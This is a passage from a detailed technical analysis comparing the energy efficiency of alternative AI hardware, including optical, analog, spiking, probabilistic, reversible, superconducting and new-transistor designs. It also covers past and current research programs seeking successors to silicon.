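Doubling the size of the matrix therefore halves the energy per operation. Dividing each chip's power by the number of values it handles per second gives the energy per value, c, which is about 80 pJ for the flash chip, 155 pJ for Lightmatter's processor and 210 pJ for the Heidelberg chip. These figures are within a factor of three, while the energy per operation differs almost 200-fold, from 0.24 to 46 pJ. Most of that difference comes from matrix size, which is 512 × 256 on the flash chip, 128 × 128 on Lightmatter's and 9 × 3 on the Heidelberg chip.

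At 155 pJ per value, an optical chip would need a matrix about 1,400 wide to match Rubin's 0.11 pJ per 8-bit operation. Large language models have matrices that wide, but nobody has built an optical chip that large. Physics World reports that Lightmatter's design could grow to 512 × 512 on a single piece of silicon. At that size it would use about 0.3 pJ per operation, which is less energy than Rubin uses at 16 bits but more than it uses at 8.

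Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, calculated the energy used by very large arrays of fixed resistors and found that the result depended heavily on their assumptions. In their best estimate, losses in the wires eventually grow as n⁴ while the number of operations grows as n², so electrical arrays, too, have a size beyond which a larger array uses more energy per operation.

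More efficient converters would help at any matrix size. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes designs that hold each weight's signal in a small analog memory. One row of converters can then set a whole n × n matrix, so the number of converters grows with n instead of n².

### The best prototypes so far

*Nature* published papers on the processors from Lightmatter and its rival Lightelligence on April 9, 2025, according to Nature Asia. It published one on Microsoft's analog optical computer later that year. The table gives the energy per operation and what each figure includes.

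| Prototype | Task and model size | Result | Energy per operation | What the energy figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Micron flash chip | Image recognition, 11 million weights | 96.0% on CIFAR-10 (96.4% in software) | 0.24 pJ | Measured on the memory arrays and their circuits; the other steps ran in software |
| Lightmatter processor | Image recognition with ResNet-18, about 11 million weights; also language and Atari games | 97.8% of full-precision accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 1.2 pJ | The processor and its light, without the host computer |
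| Lightelligence's PACE | Optimization problems on a 64 × 64 matrix | 7.61 bits of precision, 3 nanoseconds per step | Not given | – |
| Heidelberg chip | Image recognition, about 210,000 weights | 72.0% on 400 CIFAR-10 images | 46 pJ | Projected |
| Microsoft optical computer | Recognizing handwritten digits, up to 4,096 optical weights | About 98% | 0.002 pJ | Projected for a machine with 100 million weights |

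Lightmatter has given the most convincing demonstration of optical computing. Its *A New Kind of Computer* reports that its processor runs standard models without retraining. One reason is the processor's number format, which gives each block of numbers a shared scale so that the largest value in the block always fits the converters. An amplifier then boosts the result before conversion so that small differences survive. But the processor uses 1.2 pJ per operation, more than the 0.7 pJ that an H100, released in 2022, uses at 16 bits.

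PACE was built for speed. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that makes it, report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that it solved certain optimization problems about 100 times faster than commercial GPUs. On those problems it passes the runtime half of Aifer and colleagues' test, but this is little evidence of how it would perform on language models, and the review gives no energy figure.

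Researchers at Heidelberg averaged four readings to reach 72 percent, which would cut the chip's projected efficiency to a quarter. Some published figures are hard to compare. The *LightIN* chip uses 1.875 pJ per multiply-and-add with matrices of only 4 × 4, which implies a c of about 4 pJ. This is so far below the values for the other chips that it probably leaves out some of the electronics.

Microsoft's machine, described by Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, has the most ambitious projection. It avoids most conversions between analog and digital by sending the signal around a loop. Sixteen tiny LEDs shine through a panel whose pixels hold the weights, and 16 detectors add up the light. Analog electronics then apply the nonlinear step and drive the LEDs again. Each trip around the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds,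 and a converter reads the signal only after it stops changing. Each repetition also pulls the signal back toward the same final answer, which counteracts noise.

The real machine does only a small part of the computation so far. In the smaller version of its digit test, a digital computer first reduces each image from 784 numbers to 16, which takes 12,544 weights. The optical part has 256 weights and uses them about nine times, so it does around 15 percent of the multiplications. By Amdahl's law, it could improve the energy efficiency of the whole task by a factor of at most 1.2, even if the optical part used no energy. A model designed for the machine could give it a much larger share of the computation.

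The 0.002 pJ figure is projected for a machine with a matrix about 10,000 wide instead of 16, running at 2 gigahertz, about 40 times faster than the present loop. Kalinin and colleagues say this would be over 100 times more efficient than leading GPUs, which they assume perform 4.5 trillion operations per joule. Rubin performs nearly 9 trillion at 8 bits, which already reduces the projected advantage to less than 60 times. That would still be very large, but it applies only to networks that work by repeating the same step until they settle, which current language models mostly don't do.

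### Optical links between ordinary chips

Light is much closer to wide use for connecting digital chips than for computing. An optical link only has to carry ones and zeros, so the receiver only needs to tell bright from dark and doesn't have to measure exact brightness. Optical links also replace copper wires, whose energy use grows with distance. This should save a significant amount of energy, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026).

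Lightmatter now puts optical links between chips ahead of optical computing. It presents its optical processor as research for the future and says that today's problem is "interconnecting millions of chips". It also concedes that moving data would limit efficiency even if computing took almost no energy. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* says that the company showed four racks of production hardware for optical links in late 2025. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes one of Lightmatter's link products, listed at 114 trillion bits per second, as an early product, and classes optical computing chips as research.

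That speed is about 14 trillion bytes per second, somewhat less than the speed of the link between a Rubin GPU and its memory. Links like this could ease the limit that data movement places on very large training runs, and might eventually let designers put memory farther from the processor, where there is more room for it. They wouldn't reduce the energy used by the arithmetic. GPUs benefit from better links too, which makes them stronger competitors to optical computing.

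### Building a model into the hardware

A chip that only runs one model doesn't need rewritable memory. Wright and colleagues report that a rewritable cell in a computing memory can be more than ten times larger than a read-only one, and it also needs circuits for writing. Read-only memory therefore lets the weights sit closer together, which shortens the wires and fits more of the model on one chip. Manufacturers can also store weights in forms that can't be rewritten, such as the shape of a piece of glass. A patterned surface the size of a standard 300-millimeter silicon wafer could hold over a trillion parameters, while the largest programmable light panels have about 10 million pixels.

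The startup Taalas has already built a digital version, the HC1 chip, which has Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, wired into it. Wright and colleagues cite reports that it generates around 10,000 tokens per second for each user, about ten times faster than GPUs, with about a tenth of the power. A separate proposed design, which encodes weights in the routes of a chip's metal wires, has a predicted thousandfold gain in energy efficiency, but nobody has built it.

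Fixing the weights in hardware removes only part of the data movement. To write each new token, a language model also reads stored intermediate results for all the earlier text. These results differ for every conversation, so they can't be built into the hardware and need ordinary memory.

Wright and colleagues want to go further and let physics carry out the whole network, in what they call a physical foundation model. Their example is a glass tube one meter long and about a millimeter across, with a trillion parameters written into it as tiny variations in the glass. Light pulses would supply the nonlinear steps by being bright enough to change how the glass bends them. They estimate that each pass through the model would use 100 microjoules, 10,000 times less than the 1 joule needed on digital hardware. Most of the energy would go into the light pulses and the electronics at the two ends,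 so energy use would grow much more slowly than the number of parameters. No such device exists, and Wright and colleagues call their costs for the surrounding equipment rough guesses, "probably not even accurate to within an order of magnitude".

In return, the owner can no longer change the model. Wright and colleagues assume that manufacturers would release new hardware about once a year, in step with new models. If investors want a 10 percent return, a server that lasts several years costs its owner about 24 percent of the purchase price annually, while a chip that is useful for one year costs about 110 percent. A fixed chip would therefore have to do 4.6 times as much work per dollar as a GPU to break even on hardware. If better models made it obsolete after six months, the figure would be about nine times.

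Old chips could keep serving customers who don't need the latest model, as old GPUs do. But a company couldn't correct a harmful behavior by retraining the weights, and many obsolete chips would become waste. Wright and colleagues suggest keeping a small fraction of the parameters adjustable, or adding a small digital network before or after the fixed part. Either could also compensate for manufacturing differences between copies. These differences are a serious problem for a physical model because its designers have to train it in simulation, and no simulation matches the real device exactly.

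## Spiking, probabilistic, reversible and superconducting computers, and new transistors

Computing with analog memory or light reduces the energy needed for each multiplication. Other proposals skip multiplications, use noise in the computation, recover the energy used in each switching operation, or replace the conventional transistor with a different switch.

### Spiking chips

Engineers loosely model spiking chips, also called neuromorphic chips, on the brain. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and sends out a signal, called a spike, only when the total passes a threshold. A unit that doesn't spike sends no data, and the chip skips every multiplication that would have used its output. In the brain's gray matter, according to Katti and colleagues, communication uses about 1.67 of the 3 watts available and computation only about 0.05, so sending fewer signals saves energy there too.

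When an input to a matrix multiplication is zero, all its products are zero, so the chip can skip those multiplications and doesn't have to fetch the weights for them. If only a fifth of the inputs are nonzero, both the arithmetic and the memory reads fall fivefold. Spiking chips need this saving because their peak efficiency isn't exceptional. Intel's Loihi 2 research chip performs 15 trillion operations per joule, less than twice as many as a Rubin GPU at 8 bits.

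Some data is sparse to begin with. For example, a camera that transmits only the pixels that change produces little data most of the time. Speck, a chip that combines such a sensor with a spiking processor, uses 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical vision tasks, according to *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026).

Language models are much less sparse. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with a 370-million-parameter model in which zeros made only 11 percent of the multiplications unnecessary. Before each matrix, they added a gate that sets every value between −Δ and Δ to zero. They then trained the model further, penalizing nonzero values and learning Δ for each matrix. This raised the share of unnecessary multiplications to 76 percent. With a milder penalty, a 2.7-billion-parameter model reached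 about 62 percent.

Average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 41.9 to 39.7 percent in the smaller model and from 50.6 to 48.5 percent in the larger one. Random guessing would score about 31 percent on these multiple-choice tests, so the smaller model lost a fifth of its margin over guessing and the larger one a ninth.

Models that use true spikes are less mature. Engineers can convert an ordinary model by replacing each number with a count of spikes, which *SpikingBrain* (2025) does for a 7-billion-parameter model in about an hour and a half on one GPU. But large numbers then need many spikes, which use energy, or many time steps, which take longer. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) avoids this by limiting each neuron to a single spike. The resulting model is clearly worse at predicting text, and its energy saving is estimated from spike counts.

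The best hardware evidence comes from Loihi 2. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted the 370-million-parameter model that Richter and colleagues later made sparse. From preliminary measurements, they estimate that it needs 405 millijoules per generated token, about half as much as models of similar size use on a small NVIDIA GPU meant for robots and other devices. The comparison favors Loihi 2, because Qwen2, one of the models on the GPU, averaged 51 percent on six tests, against 40 percent for the model on Loihi 2. Richter and colleagues project that their sparse version would need only 75 millijoules on Loihi 2, but they calculated this from measurements of the dense version.

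How Loihi 2 compares with a data center GPU depends on how many tokens the GPU processes at once. An H100 generating one token at a time for a single user needs about 25 times as much energy as Loihi 2 for the same model. When the H100 processes a 16,000-token prompt in parallel, it needs 0.9 millijoules per token, a quarter of Loihi 2's 3.7. The sparse version is projected to need 1.1 millijoules per token on Loihi 2, roughly the same as the H100, a GPU from 2022.

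GPUs can't easily skip zeros, because their threads work in lockstep and each token has its zeros in different places. If every token needs a random 24 percent of the weights, ten tokens together need 94 percent, so the GPU has to fetch nearly all the weights.

Memory is a bigger problem for spiking chips than sparsity. Loihi 2 keeps all its weights in fast memory next to the processing units, and the 370-million-parameter model filled 24 chips. At that density, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 6,500 chips, or 2,000 square centimeters of silicon. That is ten times as much silicon as it would need with IBM and Micron's analog flash memory.

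Language models can be sparse enough for a severalfold saving on small devices, with some loss of quality, but probably not sparse enough for spiking chips to displace GPUs that serve many users at once. Katti and colleagues also think spiking chips are unlikely to join GPUs in data centers soon, partly because the networks are hard to train and the programming tools are immature. They expect the chips to be used first in robots and sensors.

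### How a probabilistic chip draws a sample

The basic part of a probabilistic chip is the p-bit, a circuit whose output jumps between two values because of thermal noise. An input voltage sets how long the output spends at each value, on average. Extropic makes its p-bits from ordinary transistors running at very low voltage.

Extropic's newest design, Z1, has 269,568 p-bits in a grid and connects each one to 16 neighbors. Each p-bit has a state of +1 or −1 and a bias, and each connection has a coupling. The biases and couplings are the model's parameters. Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues (2026), in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs*, describe one sampling step:

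1. The grid has two groups of p-bits, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, and connections run only between black and white.
2. Each black p-bit adds its bias to the states of its neighbors, each multiplied by its coupling. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and there are just three neighbors, with couplings of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and states of +1, −1 and −1. The total is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.7.
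3. The total x sets the probability that the p-bit's next state is +1, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)). For 0.7, this is 80 percent.
4. Noise picks the new states of all the black p-bits at once. The white p-bits then do the same, using the new black states.

The chip repeats this many times. Every pattern of states has an energy E that depends on the biases and couplings. In the long run, each pattern appears with a frequency proportional to e^(−E). Training adjusts the parameters until the most frequent patterns resemble the training data, such as pictures. To generate a new picture, the chip runs for a while and then reads out its p-bits.

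A good model of varied data has many separate valleys of low energy, say one for airplanes and one for dogs, with high ridges between them. A chip that changes its state in small random steps rarely crosses a ridge, so it can take a very long time to produce a varied set of pictures. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) avoids this delay by chaining several simpler models. Each one removes some noise from the previous model's output, as digital image generators do.

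Amico and colleagues estimate that one step of the entire Z1 chip uses 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, or a little over a femtojoule per p-bit. Reading out the result uses as much energy as 100 to 1,000 steps, and loading new parameters uses far more. If a task needs 250 steps and the readout uses as much energy as 1,000 steps, sampling accounts for a fifth of the energy. The chip therefore suits tasks that need many steps between readouts and rarely change the model.

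### What Extropic and Normal Computing have measured

Jelinčič and colleagues calculate that a chip of this type could match a GPU on a simple image test with about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The test uses tiny black-and-white pictures of clothes. They measured a circuit that produces random bits, and it worked as intended, settling into a new random value in roughly 100 nanoseconds. The rest of the energy estimate comes from a simulated chip and a physical model of its energy use.

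On the CIFAR-10 color pictures, the simulated chip combined with an ordinary neural network matched a purely digital model ten times the size of that network. The estimated energy saving was only about tenfold. Amdahl's law also applies here, because the digital network still uses most of the energy.

Extropic has shipped dozens of desktop machines built around X0, an earlier chip with far fewer p-bits. The company finished the Z1 design in the summer of 2026 and plans early access in 2027, according to its *From One to One Billion* (2026), which lists the chip's power as less than 1 watt. Amico and colleagues ran all their example programs, including a simulated financial market, in software.

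Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) applies the idea to language models and estimates that a small one would use 14 to 139 times less energy on Z1 than on an H100, depending on how fully the model uses the GPU. Z1 would do the sampling, and a conventional programmable chip beside it would do the rest. Several details weaken the comparison:

- The conventional chip uses 97 percent of the estimated energy, even before counting the transfer of data between the two.
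- The estimate leaves out the model's last layer, which scores every possible next token. Including it raises the energy per token from 0.29 to about 136 microjoules. On the same assumptions, an H100 would need roughly 13 to 130 microjoules for the whole model, so the saving disappears.
- In the model's sparse layers, each output depends on only 4 of 512 inputs, but the estimate for the H100 assumes that it multiplies all the zeros too. A smaller model without zeros would be a fairer rival.
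- The trained models are weak. The best are about as unsure of the next token as someone choosing among 74 equally likely options, compared with 30 for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

The last layer could run on a GPU instead, but it accounts for about 69 percent of the multiplications in a model this small, so Amdahl's law would limit the saving to a factor of 1.45 even if Z1 used no energy. In the largest version of GPT-2, the last layer accounts for only about 5 percent, so the possible saving is much larger. The energy per sample is also uncertain, because the language-model estimate assumes about 13 femtojoules per p-bit, ten times what Amico and colleagues' figure implies.

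Normal Computing uses noise to solve equations. In a circuit whose energy depends on a voltage x as ½ax² − bx, noise keeps the voltage moving, but its average settles at b/a, the solution of ax = b. The value of 1/a can be calculated from the size of the fluctuations. A network of these circuits can solve many equations together or invert a matrix in the same way.

Normal Computing says its first chip, CN101, performs linear algebra and random sampling. The chip produced data in its first test in August 2025. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) calls the test a success but reports no energy measurement. The thousandfold gain often linked to CN101 is a target for later chips, and ARIA considers it unclear how far the approach can scale.

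Some theoretical estimates are higher still. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that a thermodynamic computer could recognize a handwritten digit using less than a ten-millionth of the energy a digital chip needs, about 10⁵ kT instead of about 5 × 10¹² kT (20 nanojoules). If reading each of the ten outputs took 80 picojoules, as each value does on IBM and Micron's flash chip, the readout alone would limit the advantage to a factor of about 25.

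Other groups build p-bits from tiny magnets that heat can flip. Tohoku University's *Spintronics P-Computer Ready for Scale-up* (2026) reports measurements of a magnetic p-bit on a circuit designed for large-scale production, whereas earlier prototypes had to be assembled by hand. UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a machine with far more p-bits than Z1, so size alone isn't the obstacle. Kerem Çamsarı, who leads that work, says the main question is whether such hardware can beat conventional machines on cost and speed at the tasks it suits.

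Language models may not be one of those tasks, because they need only one random choice per token and nearly everything before that choice is ordinary arithmetic. A p-bit chip can do arithmetic by averaging many samples but, like an analog chip, needs four times as many samples for each extra bit of precision. Image and video generators use much more randomness, so they suit p-bit chips better.

### Reversible computing

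An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four pairs of inputs, so you can't work out the inputs from a 0. The gate has erased information, which must release heat. Reversible circuits avoid this by keeping enough extra outputs to recover the inputs, so Aifer and colleagues describe reversible computing as an extreme case of hardware that wastes less energy by dropping the usual restrictions.

The Landauer cost itself is negligible next to what a silicon switch uses today. The practical benefit is that a circuit that hasn't erased its values can recover the charge that represents them. An ordinary circuit applies the full voltage V to a capacitance C at once, while a reversible circuit raises the voltage gradually over a time T. The current is then CV/T, and in a resistance R it produces heat of

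(CV/T)² × R × T = CV² × RC/T

The circuit later lets the charge flow back to the power supply just as slowly. It can do so only if it still holds the information about which capacitors are charged, which is why energy recovery is combined with reversible logic. A full cycle loses 2CV² × RC/T, compared with CV² in an ordinary circuit. When T is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth as large.

Cutting a reversible circuit's energy use by another factor of ten requires charging it ten times more slowly, so a company would need about ten times as many circuits to do the same work. The extra outputs also take up space, and the circuit has to run the calculation backward to clear them without erasing them, which roughly doubles the number of operations. Servers cost far more than electricity, so a company would lose money by buying twice as many chips, even if that saved all the electricity.

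Leakage also limits how much energy a circuit can save by running more slowly. A circuit that takes longer leaks for longer, so the total loss has the form A/T + LT, where T is the time taken, A depends on the charging and L is the leakage power. The loss is lowest when T = √(A/L), and slowing the circuit further increases it.

Test chips are still at an early stage. Vaire Computing, a British startup, has made one that recovers energy from an arithmetic circuit. A useful processor would also need an efficient power supply to produce the gradual voltage changes and store the returned energy, because losses in the supply could cancel much of the gain.

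### Superconducting logic

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. A loop of such metal can carry a current indefinitely, and the magnetic flux through it comes in fixed units. Superconducting logic represents bits with these units or with the short voltage pulses that appear when a unit enters or leaves a loop. Its switches are Josephson junctions, each made of two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier.

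The most efficient recent device is a memory bit that stores information in a single magnetic whirlpool. According to Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, it uses an estimated five times the minimum energy that physics permits. That minimum, kT ln 2, is proportional to temperature. At the device's operating temperature of −269°C, it is roughly 4 × 10⁻²³ joules, or one-seventieth of its value at room temperature.

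But a refrigerator has to move the heat from −269°C to room temperature. Even a perfect one would need about 70 joules of work for each joule of heat, and real ones need several hundred or more. At 500 joules, the memory bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips would shrink to about 2,000-fold. That would still be large, but it applies to a single bit rather than a whole computer.

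In more conventional Josephson circuits, cooling can cancel the switch's energy advantage. A typical switch uses about 0.2 attojoules, or 100 with cooling included at the same rate, while one of the newest silicon transistors uses 30 to 50. Newer circuits that change state gradually, as reversible circuits do, use much less. Superconducting wires also carry signals with almost no loss, so the savings could be larger for moving data than for switching.

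That makes the shortage of dense superconducting memory a serious problem. If each bit needed a loop covering 10 square micrometers, a model with 100 billion 4-bit weights would take up 4 square meters. A designer could keep the weights in ordinary memory outside the refrigerator, but at about 5 picojoules per bit, fetching them would use far more energy than the superconducting processor saved. The wires to that memory would also carry heat into the cold part of the machine.

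Superconducting logic is therefore most likely to succeed at calculations that need little memory or reuse data many times. It is also better suited to large installations, because large refrigerators are more efficient than small ones.

### New transistors

New transistors could run existing programs, so the difficulty is making hundreds of billions of them without too many defects.

Carbon nanotubes are one-atom-thick sheets of carbon rolled into tubes about a nanometer wide. Electrons move through them easily, so a nanotube transistor can deliver the same current at a lower voltage. But some tubes behave like metal and never switch off, so a factory has to remove almost all of those and then line up the rest. In 2019, engineers at MIT built a 16-bit processor from about 14,000 nanotube transistors, compared with the 336 billion transistors in a Rubin GPU.

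Two-dimensional materials such as molybdenum disulfide form transistor channels about three atoms thick. The gate controls these thin channels very well, so the transistor can be shorter without leaking more. Manufacturers would need to grow nearly perfect layers over whole wafers and connect metal wires to them with little resistance. In 2025, a Chinese team made a 32-bit processor from about 5,900 of these transistors.

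Negative-capacitance transistors might overcome the limit that a tenfold change in leakage takes at least 60 millivolts, which neither nanotubes nor two-dimensional channels overcome by themselves. These transistors have a ferroelectric layer in the gate, whose internal charges can shift and amplify the voltage that reaches the channel. The transistor can then switch with a smaller change in the supply voltage, provided the layer responds quickly and doesn't get stuck in its previous state.

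*Can Beyond-CMOS Devices Illuminate Dark Silicon?* modeled processors made with four types of transistor designed to beat the 60-millivolt limit. The best was a tunnel transistor made of two-dimensional materials. In a processor with a 125-watt limit, it was less than twice as fast as silicon but used a quarter of the power, so it needed between an eighth and a quarter of the energy for the same task. With a 5-watt limit, it was about 2.5 times faster than low-voltage silicon. These results come from simulations of ordinary processors, and real tunnel transistors have so far performed much worse than modeled ones.

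Replacing the transistor saves less energy than the comparison of single switches suggests, because the wires remain. In the newest silicon, a switch uses about 40 attojoules and its wire about 24, so even a switch that used no energy would reduce the total by a factor of only 2.7. Halving the voltage would save more, since it cuts the energy of both by a factor of four. Neither change would much reduce the energy used to fetch weights from separate memory chips.

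### Why quantum computers don't fit

Quantum computers are far faster than ordinary ones at a few problems with the right mathematical structure, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. Multiplying by a neural network's weights has no such structure. For an n × n matrix, a GPU does about n² multiplications, and a quantum computer would need about n² steps just to load the weights. Measuring the answer yields at most one bit per qubit and destroys the rest of the state, so the machine would have to repeat the work to get a full list of numbers. Error correction also makes each quantum operation far slower than a digital one.

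### How the alternatives compare

In the table, a measured system is a working machine that runs a complete task, and a measured chip is a chip or circuit tested without the rest of the machine.

| Mechanism | Best evidence | Level of evidence | Main obstacle | Software change required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking chips | Small language model on Loihi 2 with about half the energy of a small GPU running better models | Measured system, with preliminary estimates | Little memory per chip; GPUs catch up when they batch requests | Large: sparse models and new tools |
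| Probabilistic chips | 10,000-fold saving on tiny pictures | Simulation; only the random-bit circuit measured | Readout, and digital work that remains | Large: models built around sampling |
| Thermodynamic linear algebra | CN101 worked in its first test; no energy figure | Measured chip | Unknown behavior at larger scale | Large: algorithms that use noise |
| Reversible computing | Some energy recovered from an arithmetic circuit | Measured chip | Slow circuits, extra area and power supply losses | Small for users; new circuit-design tools |
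| Superconducting logic | One memory bit at about five times the physical minimum, before cooling | Single device, with energy estimated | Dense memory and cooling | Small to moderate |
| New transistors | Processors with thousands of transistors; four- to eightfold energy saving in a model | Measured chips; saving simulated | Manufacturing billions without defects | Almost none |
| Analog memory | 0.24 picojoules per operation in flash memory | Measured chip | Limited precision, and conversion to digital | Moderate: models that tolerate errors |
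| Optical computing | Standard models on Lightmatter's processor at 1.2 picojoules per operation | Measured system | Conversion, and few weights per chip | Small for Lightmatter; large for some other designs |

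## Whether a successor could arrive in time

In 2005 the chip industry began an organized search for a replacement for the silicon transistor, with a target date of 2020, but it didn't find one.

### The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative

*Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a dissertation based on interviews and industry archives, traces how the search began. In 2003, four researchers connected with the industry's research consortium calculated that heat would limit any switch that works by moving electrons, so even a completely new one might not improve much on the best possible silicon. If they were right, most of the candidates that governments were funding had poor prospects, and a real successor would have to store bits in something other than electric charge, such as spin, the property that makes an electron a tiny magnet.

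An Intel executive proposed a research institute that would cost about $600 million a year, mostly in public money. In 2004 the industry's trade association approved a much smaller program, the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI), which paid university researchers to look for the new switch. From 2007 to 2012 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, contributed $2.75 million a year. Member companies paid about $1 million a year each, and states and universities added money and equipment. The NRI set up four university centers, in California, Texas, New York and Indiana, and shared the cost of smaller projects with the National Science Foundation.

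The NRI's first director recalled that for a couple of years the professors kept proposing variations on the ordinary transistor, because they didn't believe the companies wanted anything else. The devices were also hard to compare, because at first each center calculated its own performance figures, which proved unreliable. In 2009 the NRI introduced a common benchmark. Each team had to explain how its device would form a standard circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and estimate the circuit's speed, energy use and area. Few of the devices had working prototypes, so the benchmark mostly compared calculations. A 2015 update by Intel researchers found that the connections between devices accounted for the largest share of both energy use and delay.

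Khan concluded in 2017 that no one, including the NRI, had found a successor. Tom Theis, who led the NRI in its later years, agreed that researchers had not yet discovered "the ultimate switch", according to the National Academies' *Nanoelectronics*, and wanted the funding to continue.

It is hard to know how much to conclude from this. The NRI was small. At $2.75 million a year, NIST would have needed 36 years to spend the $100 million that specialists later estimated it would cost to demonstrate a single new device. But other funders spent more and didn't find a successor either. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had $80 million of "beyond silicon" programs in 2005–2006, before it turned mainly to quantum computing. The NRI also wanted a switch for every kind of digital chip, which is a harder task than AI requires, because an AI chip could succeed by doing one kind of arithmetic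 well.

### The tunnel transistor

The NRI's work on the tunnel transistor led to further research, including in Europe and Asia. An ordinary transistor leaks because some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get over its energy barrier. In a tunnel transistor, electrons go through the barrier instead. The gate shifts the energy levels on one side, and electrons can pass only if there are empty levels at the same energy on the other side. When the levels don't line up, almost no electrons can pass, even those with the most energy. The current can therefore fall tenfold with a gate voltage change of less than 60 millivolts, so the chip could run at a lower voltage.

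Tunneling is also what makes the device hard to manufacture. The chance of getting through a barrier of thickness d falls roughly as

e^(−2κd)

where κ depends on the material. With a plausible value for a semiconductor, 1.15 per nanometer, a barrier that is half a nanometer too thick passes only about a third of the current. Half a nanometer is roughly the width of one silicon atom, according to Shalf and Leland (2015), in *Computing beyond Moore's Law*. Defects cause trouble too, because they give electrons a way through when the transistor should be off.

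Shalf and Leland rated the tunnel transistor a medium-term option with medium risk and high potential. They considered carbon nanotubes and graphene riskier and further away. Eight years later, the specialists Morgan interviewed agreed that progress had stalled. To control the tunneling, a factory has to grow crystal layers with extreme precision, which is complex and expensive. Simulations usually assume that every transistor matches the design, but the billions on a real chip differ slightly, so the designer has to set the voltage high enough for the worst of them. This uses up much of the energy saving.

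### The 2023 interviews

The estimate that a drop-in replacement for CMOS is at least ten years away also comes from Morgan's interviews. By June 2023 the team had interviewed seven specialists, one at a time over Zoom, and hoped to reach ten. The interviewers began by asking whether the specialists agreed with published reviews that had reached this conclusion. They broadly did, though some thought a replacement was plausible later. Asking the question this way may have nudged them toward agreeing.

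Each specialist then chose two or three technologies from a list of twelve. Seven specialists would give 14 to 21 assessments, an average of fewer than two per technology. Only a few devices got cost estimates from more than one person. The $100 million for an early demonstration covers combining the new device with an older CMOS process. Proving commercial viability costs about $1 billion because researchers need production equipment for full-size wafers to measure how much the devices vary and what share work.

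Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, so the true costs could easily be three times higher or lower. Neither amount would pay for a factory. Morgan presents all of this as a preliminary demonstration of the interview method and warns that experts are routinely overconfident about the future.

The NRI's record supports the specialists' agreement about timing, so I give that agreement more weight than the cost estimates. But the question was about replacing the transistor in logic chips, so we can infer little from the answer about optical processors or analog memory.

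### Why a tenfold lead doesn't last

If a new device is L times better than today's silicon, and silicon improves by a fraction r each year, its lead over the silicon on sale after t years is

L / (1 + r)^t

The energy efficiency of AI chips improves by 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a tenfold lead over silicon disappears in ln 10 / ln 1.4 = 6.8 years. The table shows how much of different leads remains if silicon improves by 40 percent a year or by only 10 percent.

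| Lead over today's silicon | After 5 years at 10% | After 5 years at 40% | After 10 years at 10% | After 10 years at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 6.2× | 1.9× | 3.9× | 0.35× |
| 100× | 62× | 19× | 39× | 3.5× |
| 1,000× | 620× | 190× | 390× | 35× |

At the faster rate, a project that takes ten years has to start with a 29-fold advantage over silicon just to match it at launch. To launch with a tenfold advantage, it has to start with a nearly 300-fold one.

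Silicon used to be even harder to catch. Shalf and Leland write that its performance once doubled about every 18 months, fast enough to erase a rival's tenfold lead in five years. It also had enormous economies of scale, and no rival could beat that combination outside a few niches. If silicon improved by only 10 percent a year, a tenfold lead would last 24 years, so a slowdown would help successors a great deal.

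The formula assumes that the new device doesn't improve. If it improves by a fraction s each year, its lead is multiplied by (1 + s) / (1 + r) each year. A chip that uses the same memory and packaging as a GPU would share some of silicon's progress. But the starting lead often comes from a simulation, and the tunnel transistor shows how much of that lead can disappear in a real device.

The work AI chips must do also changes. ARIA originally aimed to make training large models, mainly pretraining, a thousand times cheaper. Less than a year later, OpenAI had released models that improve by reasoning at length, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways to train large models more cheaply. Bramhavar (2025), in *Moving Targets in AI*, admits that the program did not predict that training would take several forms, each of which makes different demands on hardware. ARIA asked its researchers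 whether to replace the cost target with a technical one, such as operations per watt. They overwhelmingly preferred cost, because technical specifications leave out too much. ARIA also decided to pay a team to measure the latest commercial hardware on current AI models and publish the results every quarter until the fall of 2027.

### Programs under way

ARIA's Scaling Compute programme began with £42 million over four years, according to Data Center Dynamics, and now has nearly £100 million. Half of that pays for the Scaling Inference Lab, which tests new hardware in complete server racks, and the government is adding £20 million. ARIA wants the lab to build a new experimental rack every six months, so developers don't wait years to learn whether a promising chip works in a full system.

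The lab's first three clusters are fairly conservative. One is designed to get useful performance from older, cheaper GPUs, another divides work among different kinds of accelerator, and the third uses optical switches to connect machines. The lab will also install processors that compute with light, made by the British company Lumai, according to Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*.

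In December 2026 the British government agreed to buy £146.8 million of hardware from Lumai and two other British companies, Fractile and OLIX, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). Some of the hardware will go to the national computing service for AI researchers. A promised sale can help a young company pay for manufacturing before it has other customers, though it doesn't solve any technical problem.

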